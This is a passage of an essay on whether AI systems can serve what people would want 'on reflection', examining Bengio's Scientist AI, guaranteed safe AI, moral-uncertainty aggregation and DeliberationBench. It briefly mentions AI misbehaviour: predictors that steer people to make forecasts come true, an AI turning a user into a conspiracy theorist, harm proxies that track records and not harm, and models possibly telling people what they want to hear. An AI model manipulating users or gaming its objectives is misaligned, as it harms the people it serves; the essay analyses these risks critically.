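We could test procedures against judgments that nearly everyone accepts, such as that it is wrong to torture cats for fun, and discard any procedure that contradicts them. Arbital does this when it treats a CEV algorithm as suspect if the algorithm finds that people have no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximizer. This test is sensible, but it relies on normative judgments, so even if realism is true and one procedure is right, we may not be able to identify it from observation alone.

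*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's objection to the realist view that "good" refers to a natural property, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Another community's word for "good" might refer to a different property, and Street argues that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines which community's sense of the word is better. If so, two idealization procedures could each track a real property, and designers would still have to choose between them.

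Moral truth might also have little to do with what a person would want. Forethought expects that the correct moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as weird and even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people to act on them, people might choose not to learn the correct view; otherwise, they might learn it and carry on as before. In either case, a machine that followed moral truth would no longer be serving their preferences, idealized or not. There may also be no moral truth about whether the woman should keep her bike.

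The philosopher Christine Korsgaard proposes constructing moral truths through a rational procedure instead of discovering them. Designers could then build the procedure into a machine without knowing its results in advance. But Spizzirri notes that philosophers who share this general approach disagree radically about what the procedure produces, and that behavioural data can't show which of them is right.

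One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked whether idealization could serve as a temporary theory until we understand morality better. Carlsmith had once thought something similar. He reasoned that if reflection leads to independent moral truths, people should reflect. If such truths exist but reflection misses them, people had no better method anyway, and if there are no such truths, reflection defines what is valuable. He became more sceptical because "reflection" doesn't pick out one well-defined procedure. The argument may give the altruist a good reason to reflect, but it doesn't determine whether she should read the novel.

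### Is this an ordinary kind of choice?

Someone could accept that designers need a normative premise but think this matters little, because all research depends on choices that data can't settle. Researchers choose which questions to ask, what prior probability to give each hypothesis, and how to score errors. Suppose that a bus journey takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth. The best single forecast is 20 minutes for minimizing the average squared error, but 10 minutes for minimizing the average absolute error. Someone with a plane to catch should allow 60 minutes. The best forecast depends on its purpose, but how long the bus takes is still a matter of fact.

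Similar choices occur throughout AI alignment. Spizzirri argues that when researchers assume human values take the form of a utility function, they are making a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. *Constructive Alignment* discusses "reflective endorsement", the degree to which someone still supports a course of events when they look back on it from a later time T. Researchers have to choose T, which affects the result, and decide how to elicit or infer the person's judgment. Serving people's actual choices also requires a normative premise, such as that people should get whatever they pick, so the need for one is not an objection specific to idealized preferences.

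A normative premise can also be uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would object to giving Fred the box with the diamond, and hospitals already act on such a premise when they use substituted judgment. Arbital defends CEV partly by asking what designers could do with a superintelligence that would be least like being a jerk. That standard is openly ethical, and people can debate it as they do other ethical questions. They may find good reasons to prefer one procedure even though no experiment proves it right.

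The choice of procedure matters more when a machine acts on the answer. If a bus company publishes the full range of journey times, passengers can use it for their own purposes without adopting the company's way of scoring errors. But if a machine sends back the woman's bike because of what she would want after a night's sleep, its designers have chosen the procedure for her.

She also can't find out later whether they chose correctly. Every bus journey shows how far off each forecast was, but if she is glad or sorry once the bike has gone, this only shows what she wants after a week without it, which is the result of yet another procedure. Losing the bike may have shaped her attitude, just as having an operation may make a patient more likely to approve of it. She can at least order another bike if the machine was wrong, but after an irreversible decision there might be nobody left who shared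 her original values and could object.

An accurate forecast of what people would want on reflection also doesn't commit them to following it. Forethought imagines someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special importance. Many people would buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments might not change their minds, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

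A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact that he has to decide how to respond to.

People can still have good reasons to defer to a hypothetical version of themselves. Carlsmith often imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts the ghost a lot, partly because he can understand it. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost building a civilization and becoming less recognizable to him. Fred can defer to the version of himself who knows where the diamond is because they both want the diamond. The altruist and the egoist she would become share no such aim, so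 a more accurate forecast of what the egoist would want gives the altruist no more reason to act on it.

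## What can a probabilistic world model do with the question?

A machine that only reported probabilities and had no goals of its own might seem to avoid the choice of procedure. Yoshua Bengio and others at the research organization LawZero are developing such a machine, which they call the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

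Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed collection of n observations and P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any observations. Explanations of the world gain weight if they made the observations likely and lose weight if they did not.

The training process never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who has to predict the result of their own World Cup match and can ensure they are right by predicting defeat and playing badly. A system scored on its forecasts of Nina would have a similar incentive to change her. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor under two main conditions: dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar errors, and training does not make them much more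 common. They argue that both conditions are plausible but do not prove them.

### Separating "she said it" from "it is true"

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model that learned to continue such text would repeat the claim. The Scientist AI's training data would instead attribute each statement to its source, a step they call contextualization. The system would then learn more about the people making these statements without necessarily changing its conclusion about the Earth's shape. Even a false statement, once attributed, provides a true fact, such as that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

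Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. The truth of what the source said is a latent variable. Whenever someone asserts a claim x, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation. If a hundred chemists report that a compound dissolves in water, the best explanation may be that it does, because this one fact accounts for all hundred reports.

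Some sentences are neither true nor false. "Hello!" is not a claim, and Bengio and colleagues say that "Red is the best color" looks like a claim but expresses a preference. The system can instead use "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", which is either true or false. A preference can therefore enter the model as a fact about a person, without any judgment about whether red is the best color. Bengio and colleagues list what this step, contextualization, must achieve, but do not give an algorithm for it.

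### Four questions about Ana

Suppose Ana has inherited her grandmother's house in a village and has to decide whether to keep or sell it. She has told her brother she wants to keep it. On Saturday, they will spend two hours with an accountant.

The system can easily answer whether Ana *says* she wants to keep the house, because her remark is in the data. Whether she does want to keep it is also a question of fact, but Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer how likely they are. Ana may have said it to please her brother, but she has also just paid for a new roof, which suggests she meant it. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short explanations, but this doesn't remove the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified in telling what people want from the mistakes they make.

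A forecast of what Ana will say *after Saturday's meeting* is about an event that will happen, so anyone can check it on Sunday. It may well be a bad forecast, as the simulated South Korean panel was, but it has a right answer. One complication is that Ana might hear the forecast. Bengio and colleagues want any forecast q that the system releases to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" marks an action whose effects the Predictor takes into account. Suppose Ana dislikes being predictable, and that if she hears a forecast q, her chance of saying "keep" is 0.8 − 0.6q. A forecast of 80% would lower that chance to 32% and so make itself wrong. Only a forecast of 50% stays correct after she hears it.

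If Ana instead took the forecast as advice, a confident "keep" and a confident "sell" might each be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to a separate program called the scaffold, which must use explicit rules that people can audit. The scaffold's rule would then partly determine what happens to the house. The simplest solution is not to tell Ana the forecast before Saturday.

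We can also ask what Ana would say *after a fully specified procedure*. For example, she spends November alone in the village house, reads her grandmother's letters and the repair bills once each, and on the last morning writes down "keep" or "sell". Ana has a job in the city and will never do this, but the question is still about how she would respond. The Scientist AI is supposed to answer such questions with causal models like the one for the woman with the bike.

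Nobody can check this answer directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior's, but the posterior can be wrong if the data are too few or the prior is bad. The framework also requires future events to share causal mechanisms with past ones. A forecast for the month in the village would need a similar assumption. It is reasonable there because people have often spent time alone in a dead relative's house and changed their minds about selling it, whereas CEV's extrapolation has no such precedents.

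Finally, someone might ask what Ana *really* wants. They may be asking whether she was sincere with her brother, which is a question about her present state of mind, or whether her wish would survive the meeting or the month in the village. The system can answer these questions. But suppose Ana would probably want to keep the house after the month in the village, and would probably want to sell it after a month in her city flat comparing the house with other uses of the money. If someone still asks which month reveals what she really wants, the description of Ana does not determine an answer. Even if moral realists are right that there is a correct standard for choosing between the months, nothing in her record identifies it.

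If the designers let "Ana really wants to keep the house" into the system's language, the posterior will still give it an exact probability. Bengio and colleagues point out that the data and the prior mathematically determine the posterior's probabilities, so a statement like "the posterior probability of y is below 0.7" is either true or false. This doesn't show that the statement about Ana is itself true or false, because the system can assign it an exact probability even if nobody has defined what would make it true.

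### When is a contested statement a claim?

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization must take a side on whether moral claims such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. They reply that everyone can agree on whether a particular person *said* that torture is wrong, so the data can include that fact without settling the philosophical question. They add that if moral statements do have truth values, the Scientist AI has no guarantee of finding the moral truth, and neither do human scientists. The guarantees in their argument for the system's accuracy are "for such determinate claims only". LawZero similarly says that the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

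The framework requires "x is true" to be a latent variable whenever someone asserts x, but it accepts only statements that describe a determinate property of the world. These two requirements are hard to reconcile. Suppose Ana's brother says, "What she really wants is to sell." The first requirement seems to call for a variable that is true if Ana really wants to sell and false otherwise, but his statement may not describe a determinate property of the world.

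By definition, a communication act records that someone uttered something, "possibly identified as a stated claim about a property of the world". Contextualization could therefore record the brother's remark without identifying it as a claim. The requirement would then not apply, and the system could predict who would agree with him but not whether he is right. This reading seems more consistent with how Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color". But somebody would have to tell the system which statements to treat this way, and "She really wants to sell" looks much more like an ordinary factual claim than "Red is the best color" does.

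If contextualization does identify the remark as a claim, a different problem arises from Bengio and colleagues' assumption that facts about the world usually play a central part in explaining what people say. The assumption is sensible for the chemists, who report that the compound dissolves because they have seen it dissolve. In the case of Ana's family, it could lead the system to treat her relatives' agreement as evidence that she really wants to sell, when they might agree because they each expect a share of the money. The system would need a bridge assumption to treat their agreement as a guide to which standard is right, and it would have acquired one from a general rule about how to explain what people say.

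### Two forecasts and an average

A numerical example shows what such an assumption can do. Suppose the system forecasts a 90% chance that Ana would choose to keep the house after the month in the village and a 30% chance after the month in the city. Someone who doesn't know which is the right procedure gives them equal weight and calculates

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

This looks like an ordinary forecast. If two weather models gave a 90% and a 30% chance of rain, and we trusted them equally, we would also say 60%. The next day we could learn which model to trust more. The Bayes factor is the probability one hypothesis gave to what we observed, divided by the probability the other gave it. If it rained, the Bayes factor would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so our weights on the two models would become three quarters and one quarter.

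No observation of Ana can do what the rain does. "The month in the village is the right standard" and "the month in the city is the right standard" describe the same woman, with the same history and the same responses to each month. Unless we add something to them, they give the same probability to any data D about her:

P(D | village is right) / P(D | city is right) = 1.

More data can still improve the forecasts. If the system reads Ana's diaries, it might change 90% and 30% to 96% and 14%, and the average would fall to 55%. If we could run both months from the same starting point, we might find that Ana keeps the house after one and sells it after the other. The forecasts would then be 100% and 0%, and the average would be 50%. We would know exactly what she would do in each case, so the 50% would reflect the weights we started with rather than any uncertainty about what Ana would do.

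Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI averages across them and has no drive to seek an experiment that would decide between them. This restraint is reasonable if the theories are about the world and an experiment could in principle distinguish them. But with Ana's two months, averaging combines answers to two different questions.

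*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which one hypothesis says a variable represents whether harm *has occurred* and another says it represents whether someone *has recorded* harm. While the recording process works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If recording fails, the data follow the records, so the evidence would tend to favour the second hypothesis, although the designers wanted the first. The paper's theorem that the true theory eventually dominates in independent data assumes that all the theories predict different distributions of observations. The two hypotheses about Ana's months don't meet that condition.

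Now add a bridge assumption. Ana says, "I can only think about the house when I'm in it." Suppose we assume that people are twice as likely to make such an avowal, meaning a sincere statement about their own mind, if the month in the village is the right standard. The Bayes factor is now 2, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the average is

(2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.7.

The answer has risen from 60% to 70%, apparently because of something Ana said. But suppose another designer thinks people who talk this way are usually making excuses for sentimentality, and so assumes they are only half as likely to talk this way if the month in the village is right. The same remark would lower the answer to 50%, even if both designers agreed about every fact of Ana's life, including what she said and why.

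Doctors make similar assumptions when they interpret a test, but they can measure how much more likely a positive result is in people with a disease by testing patients whose diagnosis they have confirmed in another way. To check whether avowals are twice as likely when the month in the village is the right procedure, we would need a group of people for whom we already knew the right procedure. We could give good reasons to trust avowals, and many people would accept them, but those reasons would not be measured frequencies.

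Given this assumption, the system can become very confident. Ten independent remarks of this kind would favour the month in the village by 1,024 to 1 and bring the average to almost 90%. An observer who saw only the final probability might think the evidence had settled which procedure was right.

A prior that favours short descriptions could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If the statement that the month in the village is right took three fewer binary digits to write down, such a prior could favour it by 8 to 1, and the average would be about 83% before Ana said anything. Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be neutral about causal explanations. Brevity is at least a traditional virtue in those, but it is much less clear why it should decide which of Ana's reflections counts.

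### Learning what people mean by "on reflection"

One could reply that "the right procedure" is less mysterious than this suggests, because people use the phrase "on reflection" every day and what they mean by it is an empirical matter. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what a statement means from its paraphrases, translations, implications and contradictions, among other evidence. If several readings remain possible, the Predictor should spread its probability over them rather than confidently adopt a wrong one. Arbital's suggestion that an AI could learn what its designers mean by "know more" relies on the same kind of ability.

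This reply works for many questions. Suppose Ana is about to go abroad for a year and leaves her lawyer a note saying, "Do whatever I'd want on reflection." There may well be a fact about what she meant. The lawyer finds an email saying that she had to be in the house to think. Suppose she had a 60% chance of writing this if "on reflection" meant something like the month in the village, and a 10% chance if it meant something like the month in the city. The Bayes factor is 6, so equal starting weights on the two meanings become 6/7 for the village and 1/7 for the city. The chance that she would want to keep the house on reflection, in the sense she meant, is then about 81%.

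The calculation has the same form as the one with the bridge assumption, but its hypotheses concern what Ana meant, not which procedure is right. The 60% and 10% come from ordinary knowledge of how people write, and the lawyer could test the conclusion by phoning Ana. A world model that is good at language would be very useful here, since it could turn a vague question about what Ana really wants into one that specifies a procedure.

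Sometimes there may be nothing more to learn about what Ana meant. She may never have thought about the difference between the two months, and her use of the phrase may not favour either. If the lawyer phones and she picks the month in the village, she may be making up her mind rather than reporting what she meant. She might also have used "on reflection" to mean "after thinking it over in whatever way is best". In that case, even a perfect understanding of her note would leave the lawyer with the question of which way is best.

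People may also mean different things by the phrase. Ana's brother could use it to mean a sober look at the accounts, and the company that built the lawyer's AI could have defined it in a manual. The system could report all three meanings accurately. The lawyer would presumably follow Ana's, since it is her house and her note. But that is a judgment about who has authority, and counting how English speakers use the words would not replace it.

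Even if everyone meant the same thing by "on reflection", they could still ask whether it is a good standard. A court can learn from a statute that "adult" means someone aged 18 or over, but this doesn't show that 18 was the right age. Similarly, Ana could discover that by "on reflection" she had always meant a month in the village, and decide that she would rather trust a month in the city. Evidence about usage can reduce uncertainty about what the phrase means, but Ana would be choosing a new standard rather than correcting a mistake about meaning.

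### Keeping the standard outside the predictor

The same distinction affects how designers tell an AI what to avoid. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has already specified what counts as harm, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the posterior covers any ambiguity in how to interpret that specification. They illustrate their approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. To be safe, we can act on the prediction of whichever member expects the most harm, because the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate.

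This argument works if the members disagree about what will happen, since one of them can be right about that. But suppose they agree about what will happen to Ana's house, and one counts selling it as harmful because she would regret that in the village, while another counts keeping it as harmful because she would regret that in the city. Saying that one member has the correct theory would then assume that there is a correct standard of harm and that someone on the committee holds it.

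In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm "a normative decision" that humans should make. They do not resolve whether designers have chosen the right definition, which they describe as a very difficult question. Once the designers have chosen words to describe the harmful event, the model's posterior can include several interpretations of those words, so that the system can be cautious about all of them.

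The definition affects the guardrail, which checks answers before the system releases them. The guardrail estimates how much giving an answer, rather than none, would raise the probability of the harmful event. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, which designers also have to set. In Bengio and colleagues' account, the definition doesn't change what counts as an accurate prediction. Two hospitals could therefore use the same forecasts of what a patient would say after a day's thought, or after a conversation with a nurse, but disagree about which forecast doctors should follow.

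*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) separates the parts more formally. A guaranteed-safe system has a world model, a safety specification that defines which of the AI's effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should reflect society's criteria for risk and that collective deliberation should ideally determine those criteria.

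Even with this separation, the world model may have to predict idealized judgments. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers could define harm by a counterfactual, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. The world model would then have to predict the group's judgment, which is an empirical task once someone has specified who is in the group and how it deliberates. A specification that refers only to "wise humans" is incomplete in the same way as "what Ana really wants". Even a correct proof that the AI will never do anything the group would condemn would not show that the designers had picked the right group.

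Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would completely encode everything that humans might want in every context. They don't claim to know how to write a Level 7 specification, but they propose that AI systems could help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. Such a system could show Ana that the choice between the two months decides whether she keeps her grandmother's house, but that both months give the same answer about mending the roof. She might find it easier to choose a standard after seeing where the choice matters, but she would still have to make it herself.

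### Are current models coherent enough?

All of these averages rely on the law of total probability. For an event X and a latent variable z, it says that

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. If a system says there is a 60% chance that a plant will close, but its other answers imply 75%, at least one of those answers must be wrong. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove such conflicts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models avoid them without that training.

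In one of the test questions, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each paper has been right before. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that a certain newspaper was careful, and the probability that the plant would close if the newspaper was careful or if it was careless. The correct answers fit together:

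0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this standard. Their direct answers differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The other models had larger gaps on average, especially on questions that gave the evidence in words such as "usually" and required combining several linked claims.

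Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging over several attempts would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. In every model, answers with large gaps had at least twice the error of answers with small ones, so a gap is a useful warning even when the truth is unknown, though it doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the answers conflicted, Gemini's direct answer was usually less accurate than the one implied by its other probabilities, while the reverse was usually true for Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimates of persistent gaps are rough because they rest on only 57 questions.

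Reasoning longer about the same question didn't make the models in Potash's test more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, and that built-in reasoning removes most of the error, even after ten pieces of evidence. These results are compatible because Potash compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning and didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. Together they suggest that the best current models can do the arithmetic in Ana's case, at least if the question states what each probability refers to.

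A coherence check would catch a model that gave the two months equal weight, forecast 90% and 30%, and then gave a 75% chance that Ana really wants to keep the house. It would not catch a model that answered 60% with equal weights or one that answered 70% with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, because both sets of numbers are consistent. Potash could also check whether the models' answers were accurate, because each question was built to have a correct probability. An examiner who built such a question about which month shows what Ana really wants would first have to decide the answer.

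## Can a system act well without settling on one procedure?

Ana's AI may have to act before anyone has decided whether a month in the village or a month in the city is the better guide to what she wants. Suppose a couple offer to rent her grandmother's house and need an answer by Friday. Designers could have the AI look for an action that is acceptable whichever procedure is right, or give it a job that doesn't require knowing which one is right.

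### Acting only where the procedures agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, address a similar problem in economics. People often choose differently depending on the time of day, say, or on which option a form presents as the default. Bernheim and Rangel call such a feature an ancillary condition, d, if it may affect what someone picks but an adviser doesn't treat it as part of the options themselves. If X is the set of available options, C(X, d) contains the ones the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. The person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if

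y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

Here G is the set of choice situations the adviser is willing to take guidance from. In words, the person never picks y when x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so any finite list of options contains at least one that no other option beats. They also prove that no other rule settles more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice in G. If every set of options can occur under every condition, and the person has a consistent ranking under each condition, then one option beats another exactly when the person would rank it higher under every condition.

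Bernheim and Rangel wrote about choices people make, but their test also works for choices people would make after different procedures. Suppose a forecaster predicts that Ana would rank four options as follows, with 1 as the best.

| Option | After the month in the village | After the month in the city | After two hours with the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the house for weekends | 1 | 3 | 3 |
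| Let it to the couple | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sell it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it empty | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ana would put leaving the house empty last in every case, so the other three options are unambiguously better. P* can't rank those three against each other. Letting the house never comes lower than second, but that doesn't count in its favour under P*. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that P* can leave some options uncompared because its requirement is so strong. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar gap, since its AI acts only where many people's volitions agree.

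The result also depends on who chose the columns. The rule would reject keeping the house if the month in the village were left out, and selling it if the month in the city were left out. Suppose someone adds a fourth procedure, a night alone with the grandmother's diaries, after which Ana would want to leave every room exactly as it was. The rule could then reject none of the options. Bernheim and Rangel show that, in general, adding situations to G can reduce the number of comparisons the rule settles but never increase it.

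Evidence can justify some removals. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misperceive their options. For example, when American visitors to Britain look only left before stepping into the road, we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, if Ana spent the month in the city wrongly believing that the roof was about to collapse, we could reasonably drop that column.

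But Ana might know all the relevant facts in both places. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who chooses one option a day in advance and a different one when the moment arrives. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, and others trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. According to Bernheim and Rangel, the person's choices can't resolve this dispute. We also can't just follow the choice the person makes in most conditions, because anyone could create more conditions by varying trivial details, and a rare condition might be the one in which the person thinks best.

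*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies the idea of agreement to an AI that can change what its user wants. Under its criterion, ParetoUD, the AI may follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the user could have. For example, suppose an AI could turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would then welcome more conspiracy theories, but he doesn't want them now, so the criterion rules out the plan. The paper acknowledges that inaction may be the only plan that passes, and *Constructive Alignment* expects this to be common in practice.

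Using inaction as the baseline also favours the current arrangement. If Ana's house is empty now, keeping it for weekends, letting it and selling it would all pass, because she would prefer each of them to an empty house after any of the three procedures. But if she is already letting it to the couple, no change would pass, because she would prefer letting to selling after the month in the village, and letting to keeping after the month in the city. A designer who adopts this criterion keeps the current arrangement whenever the procedures disagree about whether a change would be an improvement. That may be wise if mistakes are hard to reverse, but it needs a normative defence.

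### Giving each procedure a weight

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what people should do if they aren't sure which moral theory is right. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes the usual framework. Each theory t gives every action a a number t(a), called its choiceworthiness, and the person's credence c(t) measures their confidence in the theory. The credences add up to 1. One of the approaches covered in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

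Σ c(t) × t(a),

where the sum runs over the theories. A designer could replace the theories with idealization procedures. If Ana's three procedures get equal weight, the calculation might look like this, leaving out the empty house.

| Option | Village | City | Accountant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Let | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Sell | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5.7 |

Renting out the house has the best average, which seems a sensible compromise. Averaging to reach a compromise is easier to defend than averaging forecasts to find out what Ana "really" wants, because a compromise doesn't have to describe any fact about her.

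Averaging the scores means comparing how strongly Ana would feel after different procedures, but her choices don't determine that comparison. Suppose that after the month in the village, she would be indifferent between letting the house for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of keeping it and a 40% chance of selling it. If keeping scores 10 and selling 0, letting must score 6. If keeping scores 50 and selling still scores 0, letting must score 30, yet Ana would make exactly the same choices after that month. With these larger numbers, the averages are 16.7 for keeping, 14.7 for letting and 5.7 for selling, so keeping the house wins.

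We could ask how much money Ana would give up to get her way after each month, but a month in the village might also change how much she cares about money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about combining a person's preferences at different times, since someone has to decide how much weight to give past, present and future preferences. They add that combining preferences this way treats the person as a collection of separate moments and ignores what unites those moments into one life.

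Some methods avoid comparing strengths. The Borda rule uses only the rankings. With four options, it gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so letting gets 7 points, selling 6, keeping 5 and leaving the house empty 0. Another method, variance normalization, rescales each procedure's scores to have the same spread. Multiplying all the village scores by five would then make no difference, even if the month in the village really did leave Ana caring five times as much.

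Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that both methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously. Ignoring the strength of preferences can cause this. Suppose an AI gives the village slightly more weight on questions about the garden, and the city slightly more on questions about the furniture. After the village, Ana would mildly prefer to keep the old apple trees (+1) and would hate to sell the furniture (−10). After the city, she would hate to pay for the trees (−10) and would mildly prefer to sell the furniture (+1). An AI that ignores strength keeps the trees and sells the furniture. On each scale, that is 9 points worse than doing the opposite, so this conclusion doesn't require comparing the two scales.

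Taking strength into account creates the opposite danger. *Accounting for Context* calls an outcome fanatical if a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on it. Suppose the designer gives 1% of the weight to a year in a monastery, after which Ana would consider selling the house a sacrilege and score it at −10,000. This lowers the average for selling by 100 points, which the other procedures can't offset if their scores are 10 or less. The designer could cap the scores, but would have to decide where. So instead of choosing one procedure, the designer has to choose which procedures to include, how much each counts and how to compare their scores.

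### Asking one question at a time

A more modest system could change one belief at a time and let the person confirm each result. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) gives the basic form of the question: "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" Suppose Ana wants to keep her house for weekends and believes that the roof will last twenty years. The AI asks what she would want if the roof had only five years left, and she says she would rent out the house to pay for a new roof. The AI arranges an inspection. If the surveyor says five years, the AI shows her the report and asks whether she still wants to rent out the house.

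This is much easier to check than a forecast about a month Ana will never spend in the village. The surveyor can test the belief, and Ana's response to the report shows whether she stands by her earlier answer. After a few hundred such cases, the designers would know how often people stand by their answers once the condition comes true.

A step could also refine someone's values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recognize improvements without a fixed list of good values. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or it might explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as part of respecting the person they are talking to. Someone considering a new value can judge from their current perspective whether it is an improvement.

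Kazeev and Phan regard conditional questions as a partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. If Ana is certain that the roof is sound, she may not seriously consider the alternative. The questions themselves can also change her mind. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities were the same.

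Beliefs can also matter in combination. Ana might keep the house despite a bad roof or the loss of the bus service, but not despite both. With ten true-or-false beliefs, an AI could ask her about each one in ten questions, but there are 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so somebody has to choose which questions are worth her time.

This approach also works best when people are correcting mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe informed preferences as only a partial solution, because values can change without becoming better informed. People may deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive conditions. If Ana starts gardening and falls in love with the village, she hasn't discovered that an earlier belief was false. Someone who has adapted to a bad situation may sincerely confirm every step that keeps them in it. Requiring confirmation lets Ana reject any change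 her present self dislikes, which prevents the AI from overruling her but also protects her prejudices.

### Letting people do the reflecting

Designers could leave the reflection to Ana and have the AI offer forecasts only as advice. It might tell her that four in ten people in her position change their minds after a week in the house, and she might decide to spend a week there. If the forecast is wrong, she has lost a week but still has the house. The main drawback is time, since nobody can spend a week on every decision, and the approach also doesn't work for someone who can't use the advice, such as an unconscious patient.

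An AI that only advises people can still influence them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose in *DeliberationBench* that this influence be judged against deliberative polls. They reason that people who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to move it. If conversations with a language model shift opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that the model's influence is benign.

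The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, covering taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of six models widely used in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed one of twelve policy topics with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

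About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of ten on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, though some of this movement is presumably the inconsistency people show whenever they answer a survey twice. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. The two were positively related for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), and links this strong would rarely arise by chance. They found no such link among people who talked about travel.

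The conversations didn't reproduce every effect of a deliberative poll. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

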